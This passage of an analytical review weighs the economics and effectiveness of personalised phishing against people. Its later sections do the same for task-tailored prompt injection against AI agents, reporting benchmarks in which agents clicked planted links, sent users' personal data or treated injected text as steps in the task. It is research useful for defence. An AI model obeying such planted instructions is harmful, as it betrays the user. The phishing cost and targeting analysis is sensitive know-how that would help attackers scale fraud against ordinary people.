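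The holiday message did 17 times as well as the password reset, though neither requires facts about the individual recipient. In Braunschweig, personal facts and a more suitable topic together raised click rates only about 1.8-fold. Fake password resets are so common that many employees have learned to ignore them, which probably explains part of the 17-fold gap. An attacker can still exploit this by choosing a premise that staff have not learned to distrust.

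### What extra detail adds to a pretext

The survey by Francia and colleagues helps show which details strengthen a pretext. Each participant judged about eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. Compared with emails that mentioned only the workplace, adding a name and job title did not clearly increase the odds that people would say they would open the link, and neither did adding job responsibilities. Only the fourth level, which mentioned a coworker and a shared project, clearly increased the odds, to 2.3 times those at the first level. The middle levels may have had smaller effects, but most of the gain appeared when the email referred to a relationship and work in progress.

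How the email used those details may have mattered even more. The researchers let GPT-4o choose the sender and the story. In 300 of the 358 emails at the fourth level, a named person mentioned the participant's coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of these cases. The published figures imply that they said so for only about 12 of the other 58 emails, or 21%, which is below the 31.9% for emails that mentioned only the workplace. The model had the same kinds of information for both sets, but because it chose the senders, the sets may differ in other ways. Measuring the effect of how the details were used would require a controlled experiment.

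In the emails, the sender mentioned the coworker as a kind of reference but never posed as the coworker. The familiar name may have made the sender's unfamiliar name easier to accept.

The participants' written explanations also suggest that fit matters. In about two thirds of their comments on personal relevance, they said it made an email more convincing. In the other third, they mostly complained that details were wrong or too vague. In 76% of comments on the action an email requested, participants said the request made the email less convincing, especially when it involved passwords or sensitive documents. Comments on urgency were split almost evenly between people who thought a deadline made the email realistic and people who became suspicious as soon as they felt hurried.

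Findings from earlier studies of pressure are also mixed. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies of phishing written by language models, reports that people recognise messages based on scarcity, such as limited offers, more easily than others, and that adding authority makes phishing harder to detect. Authority may work partly because it fits the setting, since instructions from a manager are ordinary at work, while an offer that expires tonight is a familiar sales trick.

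### Requests from inside the organisation

In lateral phishing, an attacker takes over an employee's account and uses it to email that person's colleagues. The emails come from a real internal address, so checks for forged senders do not catch them. The attacker can also read old messages to learn who asks whom for what, and when, and then send a suitable request at a good time from a sender the recipient knows.

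The NIST exercises show part of this advantage. A fifth of recipients fell for the email from an invented colleague with a NIST address, and nearly half fell for the one in the director's name, even though it came from a private Gmail address. But neither exercise tested the same request from an outsider, so we can't tell how much the internal identity added. Francia and colleagues note that, in research on lateral phishing with language models, success depends on the organisation where the attacker uses the technique.

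Knowing an organisation's habits may help an attacker as much as having an internal address. In the survey, 58 of the 62 comments on the communication channel were negative. Some participants wrote that they would normally find a document in Microsoft Teams, or that their company would have phoned. An outsider who has read the company's website can name the right project but could still send the request in a way that nobody there would, while someone with access to a colleague's mailbox can copy the usual way of asking.

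### Real facts and invented ones

Social media gives outsiders another source of context. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected up to 20 recent posts from each of 200 public Instagram accounts. They used language models to extract context about location, relationships, interests, mood and events. An attacker can use events to time messages, for example by sending a birthday message only after a post suggests that the day is near. The amount of new information per post fell quickly, and the researchers conclude that 10 to 15 posts are enough.

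The models then wrote more than 18,000 emails and made up most of the specific details in them. A typical profile contained eight or nine distinct names of people, organisations, places and the like, while the emails contained between 17 and 50. Only one or two details about the user carried over from the posts. People who compared the emails with real phishing from an industry database still found the models' emails less suspicious. This result does not show whether the one or two true details made the difference, because ordinary phishing is a weak baseline and the researchers never sent the emails to the account owners.

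Attackers could skip researching their targets if made-up context worked as well as real facts. Chen and colleagues say that whether it does is an open question, and call for experiments comparing messages that contain no information about the target, invented context or real facts. The existing evidence is indirect. Francia and colleagues cite an experiment called SpearSim, in which people given more information about a target deceived more recipients than people given very little. This suggests that invented details do not easily replace real facts.

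Attackers can invent some details more safely than others. The colonel at West Point and the colleague with the unpaid invoice did not exist, but few recipients could know everyone in a large organisation. Recipients can also rarely check an order number or the name of a supplier's new account manager from memory. An invented claim about the recipients themselves is riskier, because they immediately know whether it is true.

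An attacker can reduce that risk by guessing something that is true of many people. Suppose a guess is right for a share h of recipients, who click with probability p_f when it fits and p_m when it misses. The average click rate is

h × p_f + (1 − h) × p_m.

This exceeds the rate p₁ for a generic email when

h > (p₁ − p_m) / (p_f − p_m).

If 20% click when the guess fits, 2% when it misses and 5% on a generic email, the guess needs to be right for only one recipient in six to get as many clicks as the generic email. Many workplace guesses pass that threshold. About 57% of NIST's staff had a security token, for example, so a warning about tokens was relevant to most of them without any research. Only 8.7% clicked in the token exercise, however, so this kind of relevance is not enough. Many recipients probably expected NIST itself to handle such a problem, and the email came from an outside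 address.

### Believing a message and acting on it

Chen and colleagues point out that researchers studying AI-written phishing usually ask whether a message looks plausible or whether people can recognise it, and seldom count harmful actions such as clicks, disclosures or payments. Someone may recognise a phishing message and still click the link, or find it credible and not do what it asks.

Francia and colleagues surveyed people about how convincing they found emails and whether they would open the link. Between the lowest and highest levels of detail, the average credibility rating rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of people who said they would open the link rose by a third. A small change in belief can have a larger effect on behaviour if many people are close to the point at which they would act, so a study that measured only credibility could underestimate the effect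 of tailoring.

Experiments on changing people's opinions are a poor guide to phishing, because a phishing email rarely needs to change anyone's mind. An argument about taxes has to compete with what the reader already believes, and knowing the reader's age or occupation does not make the argument better. An accounts clerk, by contrast, already pays invoices, so the attacker only has to send something that looks like one. Tailoring could therefore make fake invoices more successful even if it doesn't make political arguments more persuasive. It could also help political arguments but not phishing, because a message that appeals to someone's values may have nothing to do with their work.

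This explanation also implies that tailoring should stop helping when a request breaks a rule the recipient knows. In the token exercise, 439 people clicked, but only 107 of them (24%) entered anything on the login page that followed. Steves and colleagues attribute this to years of NIST training against sharing credentials. The premise was good enough for a click, which people make hundreds of times a day, but not for breaking that rule. Most of the Indiana students, by contrast, typed their passwords into an unfamiliar site because a friend seemed to have sent them there. A trusted sender can evidently get people to comply with a request they would otherwise refuse, at least where nobody has trained them to refuse it.

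### What should matter to a recipient with a task to finish

Some of what works on people should fail on a delegated agent, because it has no friends and no fear of its employer. In the Indiana experiment, 68% of men gave up their passwords when the message seemed to come from a female friend, compared with 53% when it seemed to come from a male friend. Attraction or curiosity may explain that gap, and neither should affect an agent.

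In attacks on AI agents, how well a message fits the agent's task should matter most. People act on a suitable request partly because it belongs to a routine, and an email assistant's job is to carry out such routines. If the user has told it to answer requests for project files, an attacker who asks for one doesn't need to persuade it further. The dress-code and holiday messages suggest that an attacker could write a suitable request by guessing what an assistant in a given job normally handles.

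A tired employee may click on a parcel notice because they happen to be waiting for a parcel. Timing should matter for a different reason with agents, which do not get tired but may be waiting for a reply, a document or an approval before they can continue. An attacker who knows the state of the task can send a message that appears to supply the missing item when the agent needs it.

Using a known sender's name should help an attacker only if the agent treats the name as evidence of permission. Personal facts could help in the same way if the agent takes knowledge of a project as a sign that the sender works on it. They also have a practical use against agents that they lack against people. An agent can use a project's name to find the right folder, so a correct fact can help it complete the attacker's request even if the fact doesn't make the sender more credible.

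Pressure is the element of a phishing message whose effect on agents is hardest to predict. A deadline can change which message an agent handles first, and the agent may treat a director's instruction as a legitimate reason to set aside a lesser rule. Language models have also learned from human writing, in which people usually respond to urgency and rank, and they may reproduce that response without the feelings behind it. Only experiments on agents can settle how much pressure adds to an attack's chance of success.

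## What personalization costs attackers and whom it lets them target

Finding out which project a manager is working on takes time or computing power, and the attacker must repeat the work for each new target. Whether this is profitable depends on how many more people fall for the tailored message than for a generic one, and how much each success is worth.

### The break-even value

Tailoring pays when the added chance of success, p₂ − p₁, multiplied by the value of a success, V, is greater than the added cost, c. Dividing both sides by p₂ − p₁ gives

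V > c / (p₂ − p₁).

Tailoring breaks even when the value of a success equals the added cost per target divided by the added chance of success. If tailoring costs an extra $1 per target and produces five more successes per hundred targets, it pays when a success is worth more than $20.

The Braunschweig experiment provides the costs and click rates needed to calculate the fraction. Czybik and colleagues report a cost of three cents per automated email, based on a total of about $120 for 4,010 emails: $20 for web searches and the rest for about 50 hours on a graphics processor at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Each human-written email took seven minutes, which costs $3.50 if the writer's time is worth $30 an hour. The table treats generic emails as free and uses the click rates for people with public profiles: 5.9% for generic phishing, 10.4% for automated spear phishing and 24.2% for human-written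 spear phishing.

| Choice | Added cost per email | Added clicks per 100 emails | Break-even value per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated instead of generic | $0.03 | 4.5 | $0.66 |
| Human-written instead of generic | $3.50 | 18.4 | $19 |
| Human-written instead of automated | $3.47 | 13.9 | $25 |

An attacker who earns less than 66 cents per click should therefore stick to generic phishing. Between 66 cents and $25, automated tailoring earns the most per target, and above $25, paying a person to write the messages is worthwhile. These thresholds are approximate because of sampling error in the click rates. The lower threshold could plausibly be from about $0.45 to $1.30, and the upper from about $16 to $65.

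The upper threshold also depends heavily on wages. At $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as the global average, seven minutes cost 26 cents, and human writing becomes more profitable than automated tailoring once a click is worth about $1.70. But few people with the Braunschweig writer's expertise work for $2.25 an hour. More thorough research also raises the threshold. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to research and write emails by hand. At $30 an hour and the Braunschweig click rates, the threshold would then be about $120.

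The formula compares profit per target, so human writing is the better choice only if the attacker has few targets. An hour of a person's time costs $30 and produces eight or nine emails, which can be expected to get about two clicks. The same $30 would pay for 1,000 automated emails, which would get about 104 clicks. An attacker with a long list of addresses therefore earns more by automating, even if each click is worth $100.

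Automated tailoring is also more profitable against some people than others. In Braunschweig, the break-even value was about 42 cents for people with the shortest profiles and $3.45 for those with the richest, because tailoring hardly raised the second group's click rate. The $3.45 figure is very rough, but on this evidence, people with the most information online are not the most profitable targets for cheap automation.

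### Why most people never received a tailored attack

Before language models, the cost of research kept spear phishing away from most people. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in several papers. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people it reaches. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, this means that

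C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N).

Generic phishing costs little more as the number of targets grows. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports that an attacker with the infrastructure in place pays hardly more to send ten million emails than five million. Spear phishing costs more with each new target because each one requires new research.

A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so has to make more from each one. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that this works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough, since fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, but the attacker must then ignore almost everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a password based on a dog's name. Knowing the name may occasionally open a bank account,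 but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

Industry figures fit this account. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Barracuda Networks, in which spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. Attackers seem to have reserved tailored messages for targets valuable enough to justify the work.

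Picking those targets is itself difficult. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking them brings a profit. Let d be the share of viable people in a population, G the net gain from attacking one of them, and C the loss from attacking anyone else. Attacking everyone is profitable when d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, or

d > C / (G + C).

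Suppose an attacker nets $100 from each viable target. If each attack costs $3.50, at least 3.4% of the population must be viable for the attacker to break even by targeting everyone. If each attack costs three cents, about one person in 3,300 is enough.

An attacker who can't afford to target everyone has to guess who is viable from clues such as occupation and address. Attacking a person is profitable on average if P × G is greater than (1 − P) × C, where P is the estimated chance that the person is viable, G is the gain from attacking a viable person, and C is the cost of attacking a non-viable one. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the attacker's estimates rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. When 10% of people are viable, the most profitable plan reaches 82% of them. When only 1% are viable, it reaches 34%. The rest escape because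 reaching them would mean attacking too many people who yield nothing.

Cheaper attacks remove much of this protection. If the cost of an attack in the second case falls from $3.50 to three cents and the gain stays the same, the best plan reaches about 99% of viable people instead of 34%, and 65% of everyone else instead of 1%. The attacker is no better at recognising good targets, but each mistake now costs so little that people who never looked promising also receive tailored messages.

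By Herley's strict definition, automated spear phishing still isn't scalable, because doubling the number of targets doubles the computing needed. This hardly matters when profiling and emailing a million people would cost only about $30,000 at the Braunschweig rate. An attacker would still need to find a million people with useful information online, and the Braunschweig search found any such information for only about half the staff.

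### Why some scammers want fewer replies

The first message often takes less effort than any other part of a fraud. In the advance-fee scam that Herley studied, a stranger promises a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Sending the opening email takes almost no effort, but each reply starts a long exchange by email and sometimes by phone, so the scammer loses time on anyone who replies and later backs out.

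This explains why scam emails often mention Nigeria, even though many people associate the country with this scam. On a website that catalogues such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Herley argues that the implausible story helps the scammer because most readers delete the email, and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

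The cost of follow-up can determine which scam email earns more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plausible email draws 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will eventually pay $1,000 each. An implausible email draws only 50 replies, but eight are from people who will pay. If each conversation costs $20 in labour, the plausible email loses $10,000 and the implausible one earns $7,000. If software can hold each conversation for 50 cents, the plausible email earns $9,500 and the implausible one $7,975, so the scammer no longer has a reason to drive sceptical people away.

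Automated follow-up should therefore make opening messages more believable and bring more cautious people into long conversations. It would also weaken a countermeasure Herley suggests, in which people who will never pay waste scammers' time by replying to them.

Romance-baiting takes a lot of labour because scammers build a relationship with the victim over time before drawing them into a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that today's operations depend on trafficked or coerced workers in scam compounds, each managing dozens of conversations at once. It also notes that language models suit this work because the scams rely on text, and because software does not need the buildings that expose such operations to raids. Automation could therefore reduce both labour costs and the risk of being caught. These benefits depend on the software keeping up the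 deception until the victim pays, which is much harder than writing one good email.

### From a click to a profit

The break-even values of 66 cents and $25 per click assume that the email has arrived. An attacker's email must first get past filters, which Czybik and colleagues had arranged to bypass. To account for filtering, p₁ and p₂ in the break-even formula can stand for the chance that an email both arrives and gets clicked. If a filter stops half the emails of both kinds, the break-even value for automated tailoring doubles to $1.32. If it lets through 90% of tailored emails but only 20% of generic ones, the value falls to 37 cents.

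Filters may well catch generic phishing more easily than personalized phishing, because text sent to thousands of people is easy to recognise. In pilot tests by Heiding and colleagues, spam filters blocked several generic emails and none of the automated ones. But the blocked emails came from a public archive of known phishing, which made them particularly easy to catch.

After the click, the attacker still has to obtain money. Heiding and colleagues include this step in an economic model of phishing. The expected profit from one email is

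m × p × q − (w × t + f),

where m is the money from a successful attack, p the chance of a click, and q the chance that a click leads to money. On the cost side, w is the hourly wage that the attacker could earn elsewhere, t the hours spent on the email, and f the fixed cost of sending it. Each email costs about one cent for web domains, because filters tend to flag a domain after around 100 emails and a new one costs about $1. Automated emails cost another four cents for the language models.

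The researchers set m at $136, an industry estimate. For q, they used the share of visitors that commercial websites turn into customers, which is 0.6% for the lowest industry, 2.35% for the median and 7.9% for the highest. The table shows their results for the median rate, after subtracting the wage that the attacker gives up.

| Emails | Click rate | Minutes per email | Hourly profit at US wage ($34.55) | Hourly profit at global wage ($2.25) |
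|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | 11.5% | 15 | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 54.2% | 30 | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| Fully automated | 53.8% | 1 | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| Automated with human corrections | 56.0% | 4.4 | $7.40 | $39.70 |

Human corrections reduce profits because they add more than three minutes of work for about two extra clicks per hundred emails. In this model, skilled people make generic phishing more profitable but make automated phishing less profitable.

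Three of the researchers had already claimed in a magazine article, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%. The newer paper says that automation raises profits by up to 50 times in large campaigns, which is in line with the model's hourly figures. At the global wage and the median value of q, fully automated emails earn about 80 times as much per hour as the experts' emails. At the highest value of q, they earn 36 times as much.

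These multiples compare profit for the attacker's working time, not harm to a given group of people. Each automated email brings in about $1.72 before costs, and each expert email about $1.73. Automation is more profitable because the attacker can send 60 emails an hour instead of two, so gaining the full multiple requires finding 30 times as many people to attack. For a fixed list of targets, the same inputs make automated phishing only 1.2 to 2.7 times as profitable as the experts' emails at the global wage, before the cost of building the software.

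The multiple also depends on counting 30 minutes of labour for every expert email, although the experts wrote one email for their whole group of 24. Dividing the half hour among those recipients gives 75 seconds each and raises the experts' hourly profit from about $1 to about $80, close to the $98 for automation. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email would not suit a larger and more varied group, which is reasonable. But the model then combines the click rate of a shared email with the labour cost of individual ones. It similarly counts 15 minutes per recipient for the generic control, though no spammer spends that long on each one.

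Building the software also costs money, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120 (260 hours at $62 an hour). To recover this at the global wage, an attacker would have to target 2,832 people at the highest value of q, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest. They also say that automation overtakes human experts at around 5,000 targets, but recalculating from their listed inputs gives about 15,000 to 16,000. A criminal who buys or copies existing software would reach either point with far fewer targets.

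Despite these problems, the model helps locate the break-even values. Multiplying $136 by the three values of q gives click values of $0.82, $3.20 and $10.74. All three are above the $0.66 at which automated tailoring becomes worthwhile, though the lowest is within the margin of error. None reaches the $19 at which $3.50 of human work beats generic phishing. If these estimates are roughly right, automation makes it worthwhile to tailor attacks to ordinary targets who were not worth seven minutes of an expert's time. At the median q, a theft would have to bring in more than about $1,060 for human writing to beat automated tailoring.

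The estimates could easily be wrong, because online grocery shoppers are a poor model for people who give away a bank password. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. They add that the profits may last only until people and organisations adapt.

### Turning access into money

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that the labour of stealing passwords never limited this kind of crime. They start from the refunds that US banks give customers after a theft. If anyone with a password could move money out of an account irreversibly and without a trace, dishonest customers could move their own money out, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks could not afford to offer refunds on those terms, so they must be able to reverse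 transfers that require only a password.

Thieves get around this with money mules, people they recruit to pass on stolen money, often with what looks like a work-from-home job. Suppose a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, which can't reverse the payment. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule therefore loses the $8,100 that the thief gained.

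Most mules handle only one transfer before their accounts become useless, so the thief needs a steady supply. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2010 report by the technology company Cisco, which put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mules at up to 10,000 to one. Low asking prices for stolen accounts also suggest that mules are scarce. The security company Symantec found stolen accounts that it valued at $5.3 billion on offer for $163 million, about 3% of their value. Sellers would probably ask for more if they could easily empty the accounts themselves. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2016), Florêncio and Herley conclude that the bottleneck in online fraud is recruiting mules rather than stealing credentials.

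This bottleneck changes the value of an extra click. If an attacker has stolen S usable accounts but can empty only K of them, the income is

m × min(S, K),

where m is the average amount taken from an account. Once S is greater than K, another stolen password adds nothing, and even three cents for a tailored email is wasted. Tailoring could still help if it gave the attacker richer accounts to choose from, but it would raise m rather than the number of thefts.

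The argument is strong for theft from US consumers' bank accounts around 2010, and Florêncio and Herley do not claim that it holds elsewhere. Their own examples from businesses are less reassuring. Banks recovered $1.8 million of the $2 million stolen from one company and $600,000 of the roughly $800,000 stolen from another. The roughly $200,000 still missing in each case would pay for a great deal of research on one finance clerk.

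Some frauds avoid the bottleneck. In romance-baiting, victims send the money themselves, so the scammer doesn't need to break into an account. Automation might also ease the bottleneck, because recruiting a mule means deceiving someone with a plausible story, and software that writes convincing phishing emails could write convincing job offers. Laundering would still cost money, but both points weaken the assumption that K stays fixed while phishing gets cheaper.

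Competition could reduce profits even where cashing out is easy. Florêncio and Herley point out that password theft has no barriers to entry and that criminals quickly copy any successful method. As more of them pursue the same victims, each earns less, and banks and email providers strengthen their defences. V is fixed in the break-even formula, but it should fall for all attackers if thousands of them adopt automated tailoring. Victims would not necessarily be better off, because they could face more attacks.

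Attackers who want information don't need money mules. Herley notes that for attackers without a financial motive, obtaining a file of customer records often completes the job. Heiding and colleagues leave espionage and sabotage out of their model because they can't assign a monetary value to success. A competitor who wants the manager's customer export, for instance, succeeds as soon as the file arrives.

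## Whether tailored instructions hijack agents more often

Tailoring attacks on agents, as on people, is worth the extra effort only if it makes them succeed more often. Researchers have tested this mainly with prompt injection. *Mind the Web* (2025) uses the term "task-aligned injection" for planted text that looks like a helpful suggestion or a system notice supporting the user's task and doesn't openly tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

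### Agents on six copied websites

The main test is TRAP, a benchmark that Korgul and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, three on each of their working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. The tasks included looking up the details of a calendar event and listing the complaints in a restaurant's reviews. On each site, the researchers replaced some text that an outsider could edit, such as an event's location or a review, with a message urging the agent to click a link or button.

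The 35 messages combined seven principles of human persuasion with five techniques for manipulating language models. Pairing every message with every task gives 630 attacks, and six models from 2025 each faced all of them once. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to a website the attacker controlled. Korgul and colleagues counted the click as success because the attacker writes everything the agent reads after it. They did not measure what the agents did next, so their attack success rate is closer to a click rate for people than to a rate of losses.

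Agents clicked in 948 of the 3,780 runs, or 25%. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. A low rate does not always mean good judgement. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in only 17% of runs, but it also completed only 22% of its tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5, so it may often have failed before the attack could work.

Each kind of message appeared equally often, so the published counts can be compared directly. Messages claiming that other users had already taken the same step succeeded in 32% of runs, while appeals to a shared identity succeeded in 18%. Telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions was the least successful of the five manipulation techniques, at 15%. Whether the agent had to click a button or a link mattered even more. When Korgul and colleagues tried the same 35 messages both ways on one Gmail task, three models clicked the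 button in 46% to 66% of runs and the link in 6% to 9%.

### Naming the user's task

Korgul and colleagues tested tailoring on one calendar task and one food-delivery task. They changed at most 20% of each message's wording so that it mentioned the user's task, and kept the attacker's goal the same. For each task, six models each received 35 messages per version, for a total of 210 runs per version. The table gives the number of clicks out of 35.

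| Model | Calendar, generic | Calendar, tailored | Food delivery, generic | Food delivery, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| All six (of 210) | 7 (3.3%) | 39 (18.6%) | 14 (6.7%) | 35 (16.7%) |

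Tailoring made attacks succeed 5.6 times as often on the calendar task and 2.5 times as often on the food-delivery task. Across both tasks, clicks rose from 21 of 420 runs to 74 of 420, a factor of 3.5 and a gain of 12.6 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that factor would be about 2.2 to 5.6. The true uncertainty is greater because the same 35 messages recur across models and tasks.

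The effect of tailoring varied widely between models. GPT-5 clicked only one more time in 70 runs. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 12 of the 32 extra clicks on the calendar task, but on the food-delivery task it clicked slightly less often when the message was tailored. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 11 of the 21 extra clicks on the food-delivery task. Changes of one or two clicks mean little, since Gemini clicked once and refused once when Korgul and colleagues repeated an identical attack. But the increases for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini are too large to dismiss as variation between identical runs.

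Korgul and colleagues describe these as the two most vulnerable tasks, which is puzzling because generic messages succeeded on them far less often than the benchmark's average of 25%. Low starting rates allow large multipliers. If agents already click in 40% of runs, even perfect tailoring could only raise the rate 2.5-fold. The other 16 tasks might therefore show smaller multipliers, and Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

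Still, this tailoring required very little knowledge. An agent that opens a calendar event is probably looking up the event's details, so an attacker who can edit the event can guess the agent's task from where their text will appear.

### Attacks that beat several models

Korgul and colleagues also measured how often an attack that worked on one model worked on the others. The 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, from 74% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Across all the attacks, the success rate on those five models was 28%, so an attack that worked on GPT-5 was about three times as likely as an average one to work on another model.

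Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the other models only 39% of the time. Much of this asymmetry comes from differences in how many attacks worked on each model. DeepSeek-R1 was vulnerable to 273 attacks and GPT-5 to 80, so at most 29% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could also have worked on GPT-5. The actual figure was 26%.

The 82.5% is also weaker evidence of transfer than it may appear. All but three of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 used a button, which worked better on every model, so the shared successes may partly reflect the page design. Korgul and colleagues also ran a fixed set of messages on every model and counted the overlap, rather than developing attacks against GPT-5. An attack refined against one model may exploit weaknesses that others lack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large public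 competition that found significant barriers to transfer between open-source and frontier models.

### A second test with the same goal

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) compared generic and tailored instructions on two web agents running GPT-4o. One experiment used 45 browsing tasks and three kinds of instruction, all meant to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside website. The generic kind just asked for the data to be sent. The task-aligned kind first made some connection to the user's task. The context-chained kind added an intermediate step that made the theft look like part of the task. If the user wanted a recipe, the agent might look for restaurants serving the dish, then need the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send that address to the attacker's site.

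On an agent called Browser-use, generic instructions succeeded 19% of the time, task-aligned ones 31%, and context-chained ones 63%. The other agent, Agent-E, has a separate planning component that compares each step with the user's request. It resisted better, but context-chained instructions still succeeded 46% of the time, and task-aligned ones about 21%.

The type of task mattered too. In a separate test on Agent-E, tailoring raised the attack's success rate from 71% to 95% when the attacker wanted to change an opinion the agent gave, but only from 0% to 19% when the attacker wanted it to state a false fact. An agent can check a fact such as a population figure against what it finds, which it can't do for a matter of opinion such as which gadget is the most influential.

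These rates do not apply directly to text on a web page or in an email. Patlan and colleagues wrote the instructions straight into the agent's stored plan or memory, so the agent had more reason to treat them as its own. A real attacker would first need to access or contaminate that storage. Comparing the three instructions is still useful because they had the same goal and entered by the same route.

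Fitting an instruction to the task multiplied success by 2.5 and 5.6 on TRAP's two tasks, and by 1.6 to 3.3 on Browser-use. Most of these factors exceed the 1.8-fold increase that personalization produced in people's click rates. The factor was only 1.3 when the attacker wanted to change Agent-E's opinion, but generic instructions already succeeded 71% of the time there, which left little room for improvement. TRAP's average gain of 12.6 percentage points is nearly three times the 4.5 points in Braunschweig. However, the Braunschweig emails contained facts about the recipient, while the TRAP messages only mentioned the agent's current task. The choice of premise in workplace phishing is a closer human parallel, and it changed click rates by far more than personal facts did.

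### What newer models resist

The models tested in TRAP date from 2025, and newer ones ignore many standard injections. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 40 attacks from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents use tools for office work, banking, travel and messaging. None succeeded. After another model rewrote each attack to match the subject of the user's task, 7 of the 40 succeeded (17.5%).

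Part of that gain may have nothing to do with the subject, because the rewritten attacks also took effect only under a stated condition and changed the content of the agent's actions instead of adding new ones. For example, an instruction to report a lower total on an invoice changes only one number in the task the user requested. Chang and colleagues made all three changes at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. With only 40 attacks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 32%.

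In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with a larger set of attacks. They compared instructions to pursue an unrelated goal with instructions to do the user's task slightly wrong. If the user asks for a monthly payment of 50, an unrelated attack might change the account password. A related error would schedule the payment for the wrong day, and a related harm would pay 51. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo tasks. It leaves out one model that its developers had specially trained to resist injection.

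| Model | Unrelated goal | Related error | Related harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |

Every model was much easier to push into a related error than into an unrelated action. But an attacker who wants the password gains nothing from making the agent schedule a payment on the wrong day. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the attacker's goal along with the wording, and that their results do not show that a related instruction is better at achieving a fixed goal. They also counted a related attack as successful if the agent made the specified tool call, but required an unrelated attack to change the state of the simulated accounts.

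The last column is more relevant to attackers, and it shows gains of only 1 to 8 percentage points. Even this column includes outcomes worth very little, such as overpaying the user's chosen recipient by 1. An attacker who wants a valuable outcome may find few that resemble the user's task.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a similar pattern in industrial documents. Across 3,000 trials, instructions to falsify the content of the task succeeded most often for every task, at rates between 74% and 97%. Here, too, the types of attack had different goals.

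Repeated revision raises success much more than any of these changes. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), standard injections against seven agents succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack in response to the agent. Success rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. Some of that rise comes from having more attempts. The attacks succeeded less often when the goal was to change something in an application, which usually matters more to an attacker than causing a wrong answer. On those goals, they succeeded 8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

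This procedure tailors attacks to both the task and the model. It suggests that the low success rate of generic attacks against most current models is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against an attacker willing to keep trying.

### Why fitting the task might work

One explanation is that a message naming the user's task makes it easier for an agent to mistake the attacker's instruction for a step in that task. Two agents in TRAP made this mistake in their written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 saw a planted button in an email preview and concluded that clicking it would reveal the rest of the email, which the user had asked about. Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided that a policy notice was blocking some restaurant reviews and that it had to accept the terms to read them.

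*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, found the same behaviour in GPT-5, which often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for the requested work. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, so a user who checks only whether the work is finished would often miss the attack.

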